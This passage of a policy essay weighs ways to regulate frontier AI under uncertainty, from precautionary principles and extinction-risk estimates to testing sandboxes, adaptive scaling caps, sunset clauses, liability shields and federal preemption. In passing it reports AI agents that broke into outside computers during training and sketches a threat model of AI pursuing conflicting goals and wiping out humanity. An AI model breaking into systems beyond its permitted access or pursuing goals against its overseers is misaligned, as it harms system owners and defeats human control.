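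The strong precautionary principle forbids an activity until the people behind it show it is safe. It would reject both latitude and the modest duty, since the duty lets a developer release a model without showing it is safe. Taken literally, it would also reject many safety rules, because a rule that delays a useful medicine can kill people too. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem disputes three of Peterson's premises in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* Even if the principle is coherent, a government can't follow the strong version when both acting and waiting might do serious harm.

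Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, based on the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for using maximin: the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains from taking the risk, and faces an outcome that hardly anyone could accept. Gardiner adds that the danger must be realistic. The modest duty fits these conditions fairly well, since $6 billion is small beside a $10 trillion loss. A halt to AI development fits them badly, because many people care a great deal about the cures and income they would give up.

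The fourth version, in Sunstein (2006), *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, has two parts. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept some costs now to keep the option of preventing it later. If the harm could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. The first part reverses the usual argument for latitude, which assumes that waiting preserves the option at no cost. Here the government may have to act early to preserve it, perhaps by requiring developers to report incidents and keep the ability to shut a model down. The second part supports the duty only if it would make the worst case less likely or less harmful at an acceptable cost.

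In a later essay, Sunstein explains why that cost matters. A society that faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and spends heavily to eliminate the first may have no money left for the others, or for a disease that is 90 percent likely to spread. A society can't afford to guard against every worst case, so officials still have to decide which dangers are credible enough to spend money on preventing.

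### Can extinction estimates guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. There are no similar cases to estimate from, whereas an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents. There is also no theory of technological progress and government comparable to the physics that astronomers combine with records of smaller impacts to estimate the danger from a huge asteroid. That leaves guesses, which might still be useful if they came from people with excellent forecasting records.

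Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such records can't help. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is otherwise just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000 and still have an excellent record.

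The guesses also vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

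Narayanan and Kapoor then argue on moral grounds that a government has to justify its use of power to the people it restricts, so it shouldn't limit their freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." If officials want to stop a company from publishing a model's weights, they should be able to explain the danger to people who would have used the model, and a probability estimate that its own author can't explain isn't enough.

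Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate much existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetically modified crops without precise probabilities. Tokson concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these, but sees no reason to wait for exact figures when many experts are alarmed. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad. The tournament's expert median of 3 percent suggests that this majority depends on which experts answer and how the question is worded.

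Tokson also thinks the estimates have some basis in experience. A forecaster can estimate three probabilities and multiply them: that people will build AI that surpasses them, that it will pursue goals that conflict with theurs, and that it will then wipe them out. Existing systems provide some evidence about the first two, and the species that humans have driven to extinction provide some about the third.

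This method makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but multiplication also magnifies disagreement. Someone who puts the three steps at 50, 20 and 10 percent gets a 1 percent chance of extinction. Someone who puts them at 90, 60 and 50 percent gets 27 percent, although their estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of five. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest about AI forecasts, gives a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, compared with the range of 7 to 35 percent under discussion in the contest. Much of the difference came from how Bates handled uncertainty about each step.

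Tokson recommends maximin and says it supports regulation that reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. Reducing that risk is a sensible reason to regulate, but maximin doesn't provide it, because maximin doesn't take into account how likely a disaster is. Minimax regret supports Tokson's conclusion better.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that policy shouldn't rely heavily on an estimate of extinction risk, and Tokson is right that a government may act without one. Their disagreement matters less than it first appears for a modest duty to test models and report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help even if the extinction risk were negligible, and this duty can meet that standard because it also helps against ordinary criminals who use AI to hack hospitals. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor wrote with people who take extinction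 much more seriously, supports transparency from developers and independent audits.

The dispute matters much more for a halt, which would be hard to justify by cybercrime alone. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a stronger claim than saying the case for restriction is unproven. One reader rightly objected beneath the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways," since we can't be confident that a restriction raises the chance of extinction if nobody can estimate that chance.

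### Worst cases on both sides

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes two errors a government could make when deciding whether to sign a proposed treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence. If it wrongly signs, the country may lose economic, medical and military benefits and fall behind countries that cheat. By the paper's account, wrongly refusing is far worse because humanity may die out.

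But the benefits of AI could include preventing other catastrophes. Sunstein warns that strict precautions can eliminate "miracles" along with disasters. If a halt delays AI that would have designed a vaccine in time to stop a deadly pandemic, the worst case under the halt is a catastrophe too.

This problem grows with the length of the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each year brings a 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic that does $10 trillion in damage, and that advanced AI would halve that chance. Each year of delay then costs an expected $5 billion. If the modest duty delays AI by a month, that adds about $0.4 billion to its $6 billion cost. A ten-year halt would cost an expected $50 billion from pandemics alone.

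Tiny chances of extinction can change the result of this comparison as well. If AI would also cut the yearly chance of extinction from other causes by one in a million, a one-month delay would cost an expected $6.7 billion, more than the duty would. Supporters of precaution who rely on a minute probability of extinction have to let their opponents rely on one too.

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't sacrifice too much. A duty that costs little and causes little delay comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a long halt does. He also thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if the measures later prove excessive. He acknowledges that this is a judgment decision theory can't supply.

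Preparing for harm from any source reduces the need for such judgments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), another essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether or not the attacker used AI. But the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, partly because it is easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large. Resilience also helps little against extinction, since recovery would be impossible.

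### Who takes the risk and who gains

Option value and all of these decision rules treat society as a single person choosing for itself. In practice, some people gain from a release and others bear the danger. Suppose an early release earns a developer and its customers $10 billion and exposes everyone else to an expected loss of $8 billion. Society gains $2 billion on average, but the people exposed to the loss get none of the gain and may never have heard of the model.

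Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that introducing a technology that people have little experience of using is a social experiment on the public, whether or not anyone has asked them. Medicine treats this as a serious moral problem. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog discussing the paper, points out that a revolutionary cancer drug would need about a decade of trials before anyone could sell it, while Apple could sell the iPhone without any, though nobody knew what smartphones would do to society.

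Medical researchers ask each subject for informed consent, but Van de Poel doesn't think this can work for most technologies. A company can't identify everyone a new system might affect, and requiring unanimous consent would let one person veto something that benefits millions. People who live near a nuclear reactor can't individually decline its risk the way a patient can decline a drug. People also can't give informed consent to dangers that nobody knows about yet.

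Van de Poel instead derives 16 conditions from the ethics of medical experiments. These include learning what one can by other means first, expanding gradually, watching for harm and being able to stop. Democratic bodies should approve the experiment, the people exposed should be able to influence it and withdraw from it, and the hazards and benefits should be fairly distributed. Anyone who suffers irreversible harm should receive compensation.

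Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Anthropic began with a restricted release of Mythos, a form of gradual expansion. But once a model's weights are published, nobody can stop the experiment, and compensation is unlikely when victims can't trace the harm to a model. Withdrawal is often impossible too, since refusing to use a model doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who uses it.

The condition of democratic approval is harder to judge. A legislature that openly debated latitude and voted for it would meet the condition, even if some voters disagreed. Congress hasn't done that. Its failure to pass an AI law reflects deadlock as much as approval, and the Senate refused to block state AI laws.

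None of this automatically rules out latitude. Van de Poel says sufficiently strong moral reasons can override any of the conditions, which he offers as a framework for argument rather than a checklist. He also warns that trying to foresee every danger can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo," in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet. Critics of extinction estimates could cite the same warning.

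### Who should have to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on people who want to restrict freedom. Van de Poel's account suggests that people who expose others to an experiment also have to justify doing so. A hospital patient can reasonably reject a developer's belief that its model is safe, just as a developer can reasonably reject an official's belief that the model is dangerous.

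Defenders of latitude can fairly say that a government with no special rules for AI developers isn't imposing anything on anyone. But a liability shield or federal preemption uses government power against injured people and states, based on a contested belief that AI is safe enough. If Narayanan and Kapoor's principle counts against a ban on open models, it counts against these measures too.

Putting the whole burden of proof on developers would go too far the other way. Thierer's complaint that precaution presumes a new product guilty has force for frontier AI, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless in every possible use, and requiring such proof would amount to a ban. People with incurable diseases could also object that they never consented to the delay, and that a law that keeps a treatment from them actively harms them.

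Courts already separate two burdens that this argument tends to combine. One side may have to produce evidence while the other still has to persuade the judge. Frontier AI developers have the systems and the records, so a government could require them to test their models and hand over the results, but the government would still have to show that a danger justified stopping a release. The modest duty does roughly this. It gives bystanders some of the protection they can't get by refusing consent, without requiring a developer to prove something that can't be proved.

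For some dangers, it would be fair to shift more of the burden of persuasion to the developer. If tests show that a model could help someone make a pathogen that kills thousands of people, the developer can reasonably be expected to show that its safeguards work before release, much as a rocket company must show that a launch won't endanger people on the ground. A developer can support such a claim with evidence because it concerns a specific danger.

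## Latitude with conditions attached

A government can leave frontier developers mostly free while making that freedom easier to end, and several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to do this. The two-period example suggests asking whether each proposal produces information about harm, whether it raises the chance that the government will withdraw latitude in time (q), and whether the government can easily remove any restriction that proves unnecessary, so that the chance of repeal (r) stays high.

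### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments restrict developers very little for now and spend heavily on the capacity to regulate them well later. They start by assuming that AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with major military uses will end up under some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

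The assumption about military uses is a problem for people who want latitude to last. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI might become comparably important to national security, the government will eventually step in, and more clumsily if it hasn't prepared.

Winter and Bullock want developers to publish what they can safely disclose and to report more sensitive information to a federal agency, with independent auditors checking both. They also want the government to hire more experts, test models itself and set voluntary security standards for AI companies. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of the American equivalent.

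They also recommend stronger whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves catastrophic risk, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would cover warnings about "substantial and specific" dangers even when no one had broken a law. Covering legal conduct matters because, as Winter and Bullock point out, releasing a model as capable as Mythos to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

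### Do these measures cost almost nothing?

Winter and Bullock say the burden on AI companies would be "negligible." Their best example is the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and later abandoned. It would have required about five companies to send what Winter and Bullock call "one email" every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details and stressed the need to keep the reports secure, but no affected company objected to the basic idea.

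Sending the email is the cheapest part of complying with such a rule. The email had to contain the results of safety tests and describe how the company protected its model weights. A company that already did this work would spend little on reporting it, but others would have to spend more, which may be a good reason for the rule. A dangerous test result can also help plaintiffs, which gives companies a reason not to test, so a duty to report tests works better alongside a duty to carry them out.

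Audits take more effort, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge, but probably not much for these companies. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Even if Anthropic's own staff spent ten times as long helping, the expense would be tiny for a company of its size. A leak of trade secrets from an auditor or an agency could cost far more.

The two-period example shows how small the burden has to be. Suppose the duties impose a burden of 0.1 units in each period, which is 1 percent of the benefit of benign AI. The total is 0.2 units, and each percentage point of q is worth 0.04, so the duties are worthwhile if they raise q by more than five points. If the burden were 1 unit in each period, they would have to raise q by more than 50 points. The claim that the burden is negligible is therefore plausible for reports and whistleblower protection,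 but it would stop being true if the reports grew into a licensing system.

Winter and Bullock are less convincing about how much public money to spend. They would accept "an almost unlimited amount" because, they argue, a 5 percent chance of helping with so important a transition would justify the expense. The same argument could justify nearly any AI program. Their proposals don't need it, since a national government can easily afford to hire a few hundred specialists.

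### Will officials use the capacity?

Preparation can raise q a good deal. In the earlier illustration, q was only 20 percent with 16 months of warning, because a statute took 23 months. If drafting and hiring in advance cut that time to 12 months, the statute would arrive in time and q would rise to 60 percent. With only eight months of warning, the statute would still be late.

Even the higher figure leaves a 40 percent chance that nobody acts. Preparation only speeds up a government that is already willing to act. Bullock (2026) admits that he can't promise everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. The history of commercial spaceflight suggests that this is a serious gap, since Congress kept extending a ban on safety rules after the regulator had said it was ready for them.

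The opposite worry is that officials will use their new powers too eagerly. Winter and Bullock answer that collecting reports and testing models don't lend themselves to abuse. This is a good defense, but such narrow powers also limit what the plan can achieve. An agency that can only collect information can't stop a release, so someone else has to hold that power.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They describe a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The same powers might be needed if a model became dangerous. Winter and Bullock don't claim to have a solution. As one safeguard, they suggest letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but officials don't need AI to punish a company in a contract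 dispute.

An agency's capacity may also not last. A reader commenting on Bullock's article noted that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which makes it harder to build an expert staff there. An agency could spend years recruiting people who can test frontier models, then lose them after an election.

Radical optionality therefore does well on information and barely changes r, because it imposes few restrictions that anyone would need to repeal. Its effect on q depends on whether Congress also gives someone the authority to act.

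### Supervised testing before release

Guerreiro and colleagues give that authority to a regulator. In their model, the regulator either lets a developer release a new AI system to everyone or restricts the developer to a test on a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it.

A test with more users is more likely to reveal harm, but it also causes more harm if the system is bad. Suppose, for example, that each user gains 1 unit per period and is equally likely to do 0.2 or 2.8 units of harm to other people. The expected harm is 1.5 units, so releasing the system to everyone would lose an expected 0.5 units per person. But the regulator could still gain from a test, because if the harm turned out to be only 0.2, each user would add a net 0.8 units in the next period.

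Let x be the share of the population in the test, and suppose the chance of learning the truth is the square root of x. If both periods count equally, the expected gain per person is

0.4 × √x − 0.5 × x.

The 0.4 is the expected value of a 50 percent chance of gaining 0.8. The best test covers 16 percent of the population and has a 40 percent chance of revealing the truth. It yields an average gain of 0.08 per person, whereas releasing the system to everyone for both periods would yield an average loss of 1 per person.

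A simpler policy would be to make developers pay for the harm they cause. The model by Guerreiro and colleagues suggests that such liability requires some agreement on how dangerous AI is, although Weil argued for it on the grounds that it requires none. A developer that expects to collect 1 unit from each user and pay out 0.5 for harm will release the system at once. It will actually pay 1.5 per user on average, but will learn this only after the release.

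Bankruptcy makes the problem worse. If the developer can't pay more than the 1 unit it collected, it earns 0.8 in the good case and loses nothing in the bad one, so it will release the system even if it agrees with the regulator about the danger. A tax set in advance could correct for a developer's optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believed, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

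The authors still see a role for liability. They expect it to work well when developers know much more than regulators, both groups largely agree about the risks, and victims can prove what hurt them.

Supervised testing produces information directly. It also raises q, because the developer needs approval to expand and the government can stop a system that failed its test without passing a law. It keeps r fairly high, since a good result ends the restriction. But a cautious regulator could keep asking for another test, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that large companies might capture the regulator and that compliance costs might discourage innovation.

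Regulators already have some experience with such tests. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. A badly designed payment app can hurt roughly as many people as use it, so limiting the number of users limits the damage. In the model, too, harm is proportional to the number of users. That assumption is reasonable for AI tutors but wrong for an AI system that helps people break into computers, where one malicious tester could harm millions of people who were never in the test. For such a system, the regulator would have to choose testers carefully or keep the test in a laboratory.

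Reversibility is another limit. When a release can't be undone, the paper's model drops the second period, and the regulator either allows the release or forbids it. This all-or-nothing choice is too drastic, because in Gans's model a partial release could still be worthwhile in that situation by keeping the rest of society free of the technology. But it fairly describes published model weights, because a developer can't publish them to only 16 percent of the population.

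### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Some risks grow with the scale of a technology, and a single decision to approve or withdraw it may come too early or too late. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who caps how far a developer may scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives, both from scaling up and from waiting. In the model, the regulator can stop further growth but can't shrink what already exists.

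The developer may know more than the regulator and is more eager to expand. It may bear only a share of the harm, or capture an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the developer wants or how it learns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should cap the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. The developer pays nothing below the cap and faces an unlimited penalty above it. No other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer knows and however far its interests differ from society's in the ways the model allows.

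A simplified example shows why the policy can still work when the developer has private knowledge. Suppose that for each unit of scale, society gains 1 if the technology is safe and loses 3 if it is harmful, while the developer gains 1 or loses 1. Society should expand if the probability of harm is below 25 percent, but the developer will want to expand if it is below 50 percent. If the developer stops short of the cap, its information must put the probability above 50 percent, so stopping is better for society too. If the developer privately puts the probability at 40 percent, it will expand when society would be better off if it didn't, but the cap limits how far.

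The cap can be tight even when expansion looks good on average. At a 20 percent probability of harm, each unit of scale is worth 0.2 per quarter to society. Suppose news next quarter will change that probability to either 10 or 30 percent, with equal chances, whether or not anyone expands. A unit added now yields 0.2 this quarter and an average of 0.2 in each later one. If the regulator waits and allows expansion only after good news, the average yield is 0.3 per later quarter. Waiting is better if the technology will last at least three more quarters. If the news came only from using the technology, the regulator would learn nothing by waiting, so it should allow some growth.

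The other main result is that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. The proof assumes a finite number of possible technology levels. A regulator that had promised a fixed schedule would want to break the promise when the evidence changed, but an adaptive limit already adjusts to new evidence.

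This is attractive for both q and r. Growth stops after bad news without a new law, and the cap loosens if the news is good. A cap also slows entrenchment, since fewer customers and public services come to depend on a technology before people know whether it is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower scaling can give people time to fix the technology or build institutions around it.

But the result assumes a regulator that wants what is best for society, can measure the technology's scale and can enforce the cap. In practice, it isn't obvious what to measure. A cap on training computation wouldn't cover gains from letting an AI system think for longer, and a cap on users would do little about a system that its developer uses only internally. The model also includes only one developer, so it doesn't address a rival in another country that keeps growing.

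The guarantee of good behavior also holds only if the regulator's aims stay the same. A new administration with different priorities could change the cap for reasons unrelated to evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, and that regulators may not need to act for some time.

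### End dates and triggers

A sunset clause ends a rule or an exemption on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause changes what happens if the legislature does nothing, which is the most common outcome, so it matters more than people usually assume when they treat it as a harmless compromise.

To see the effect in the two-period example, suppose the legislature has the same chance of making a needed change whichever policy is in force, and never makes a mistaken change. The table compares permanent policies with ones that switch automatically after the first period.

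| Starting policy | Legislature never acts | Acts half the time it should | Always acts when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude with no end date | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Latitude, replaced by the rule unless renewed | 8.8 | 10.4 | 12 |
| Rule that expires unless renewed | 8.8 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Rule with no end date | 9.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 |

At a 20 percent probability of harm, the rule is the safer policy to fall back on, so an end date improves latitude and makes the rule worse, unless the legislature always acts when it should. At 10 percent the result reverses, and an end date on latitude would do more harm than good. A legislature should therefore choose the policy it would prefer if it never managed to vote on the subject again.

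The improvement also disappears if the legislature renews latitude out of habit, as Congress did with the spaceflight exemption. Latitude that is always renewed is worth 8, the same as latitude that nobody can withdraw. And the second row assumes that a finished rule is ready when the exemption ends. Without one, the government regains only the permission to start writing it.

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that brings a duty into force once it is met. For example, a law could require a developer to pass an outside security review within 30 days after a government test shows that its model can break into a well-defended network without help. Such a duty needs no new vote, so it could take effect within two or three months of a warning, whereas a statute like California's took 23 months. A trigger also spares developers the cost of the review if no model ever shows that ability.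 Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules of this kind.

The difficulty is choosing a condition that will still make sense years later. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a spending threshold can stop reflecting what models can do.

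Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions because it can act faster than a legislature. Updates would make the trigger more accurate but less automatic, since an agency that can redefine the condition can also delay the trigger. One solution would be to let the agency add tests freely but require it to publish its reasons before removing one. It would also help if government testers measured the condition, because a developer that runs the decisive test has a reason to test less rigorously.

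### A liability shield in exchange for oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different way to persuade developers to accept oversight. A government commission would license private organizations to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these organizations, submit to its audits at least once a year and receive a certificate. In return, the developer would gain immunity from tort suits by people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models.

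A developer would lose the shield by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private regulator could revoke it if the developer broke the standards. The shield wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so people could still sue OpenAI over agents that broke into outside computers during training. Consumer protection and civil rights law would still apply.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, because a company liable for every misuse of such a basic technology would be paying for most of the crime in the country. He also cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with about 85 percent under a federal program for vaccine injuries.

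The comparison is only partly convincing, because a model may help write a criminal's plan while a phone line only carries it, and the developer can train the model to refuse. Ball also notes that many companies with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the comparison supports combining protection with strong oversight.

This bargain is weak if developers have little fear of being sued, because the shield is then worth little to them. Suppose certification costs a developer $30 million a year. If it expects to pay $100 million a year in lawsuits over customers' misuse, it will get certified. But victims of AI-assisted attacks often can't tell which model the attacker used, so the developer may expect to pay only $10 million. In that case it won't get certified, and the proposal will do nothing to make its models safer. Certification might still attract customers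 in regulated industries, as Ball expects, but that would give developers a reason to be certified only for what those customers care about.

Developers might also choose the most lenient private regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a bad regulator's license, which would remove the shield from every company it had certified. A careful developer would then avoid sharing a regulator with a careless one. But if three of the four leading developers used the same regulator, officials might be tempted to give it another chance, because revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

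This proposal would produce more information than ordinary tort law. Private auditors would hold most of it, so the law should require them to pass on signs of serious danger. The proposal keeps r high, because a developer that finds the standards pointless can leave. It does less for q, because nobody in the system can stop a dangerous release. The worst penalty is losing the shield, which returns the developer to the position every American developer is in today.

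The shield may also be difficult to repeal, as Section 230 has been. Ball suggests a variation in which the shield could cover only smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that amount, the developer would either lose the shield or start with only a presumption that it had been careful. Developers would then still have a reason to prevent the largest disasters, though courts still couldn't collect more than a developer owns.

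### The Great American AI Act

Congress has also considered trading freedom for oversight. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

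This was a much better offer than the ten-year moratorium of 2025, which gave the public nothing in return. Labor unions and consumer advocates still opposed the freeze on state laws, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reports. A safety group complained that the federal part did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters of latitude could object that three years is too short to reassure investors. ICLE, for instance, wants Congress to keep states out of AI design and training altogether.

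The audits would have produced information that no American agency can now demand, but they would have taken place only twice a year. If AI capabilities double every four months, they double one and a half times between audits. At the fastest pace considered earlier, when a warning lasts about eight months, a dangerous ability that appeared just after an audit could go unnoticed for six of those months. The audits would therefore have worked best alongside a duty to report serious incidents and test results as they happened.

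The effect on q is less encouraging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress has a 30 percent chance of acting in time on a new danger and the states independently have a 40 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them acts is then 58 percent. If Congress blocks the states, it falls to 30 percent, and the audits would have to nearly double the chance of federal action to make up for the loss. This example overstates the states' contribution, because they can't replace every federal power and the chances of state and federal action aren't independent. But states have passed frontier AI laws in the past two years, and Congress has not.

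Winter and Bullock propose that, in such exchanges, Congress should first decide how to regulate a subject and then preempt state law on that subject only. It could do both in one bill, for example by replacing state disclosure laws with a federal one. They say Congress has always done this with new technologies, and that the 2025 moratorium would have been the first exception. Under this rule, a federal standard for safety plans could replace the plans required by California and New York without blocking a state law on a different subject, such as the theft of model weights.

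The sponsors released the draft to collect comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)). In July they drew the FRONTIER Act from the draft, and Ripon Advance reports that its duties would vary with the developer's size. The three-year freeze has apparently not become a separate bill.

Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act after the new Congress meets in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to push Democrats toward lighter regulation. That makes another exchange of preemption for federal duties quite likely, perhaps again with a time limit.

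### The day preemption expires

If Congress passed a three-year freeze that began in July 2027, the states would regain their power to regulate AI development in July 2030. Existing state laws, such as SB 53, would probably become enforceable again unless the states had repealed them.

Those laws would be badly out of date. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would be about 500 times as long after three years as when the freeze began. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, it would be about 35 times as long. If a state then began drafting a new law and took as long as California did, the law would take effect in June 2032, almost five years after the freeze began.

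The states might also have lost the people who could write the law. A legislature has little reason to pay for AI expertise it can't use, and an official who spent three years unable to enforce anything would probably have found another job. Developers would have grown richer, and they could argue, with some truth, that ending three years of a single national policy would cause chaos.

Congress would then face pressure to extend the freeze. The ban on internet taxes also began with a three-year term and became permanent. A sunset does give opponents an important advantage, because supporters would have to pass a new law to keep the freeze. This is a real obstacle, since Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, as Winter and Bullock note. But Congress can attach an extension to a bill it has to pass anyway, as it did for spaceflight in the annual defense bill.

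Better drafting could prevent some of these problems. Congress could let states pass laws during the freeze that take effect when it ends, which would remove the two-year delay and give developers time to prepare. It could share the audit results with state officials so they would know what to regulate. It could also add a trigger that returned power to the states early if an audit found a specified danger and no federal rule followed within, say, 90 days.

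That trigger would give developers who prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones a reason to help Congress write the federal rule quickly. Under a plain three-year freeze, those developers do best if Congress does nothing.
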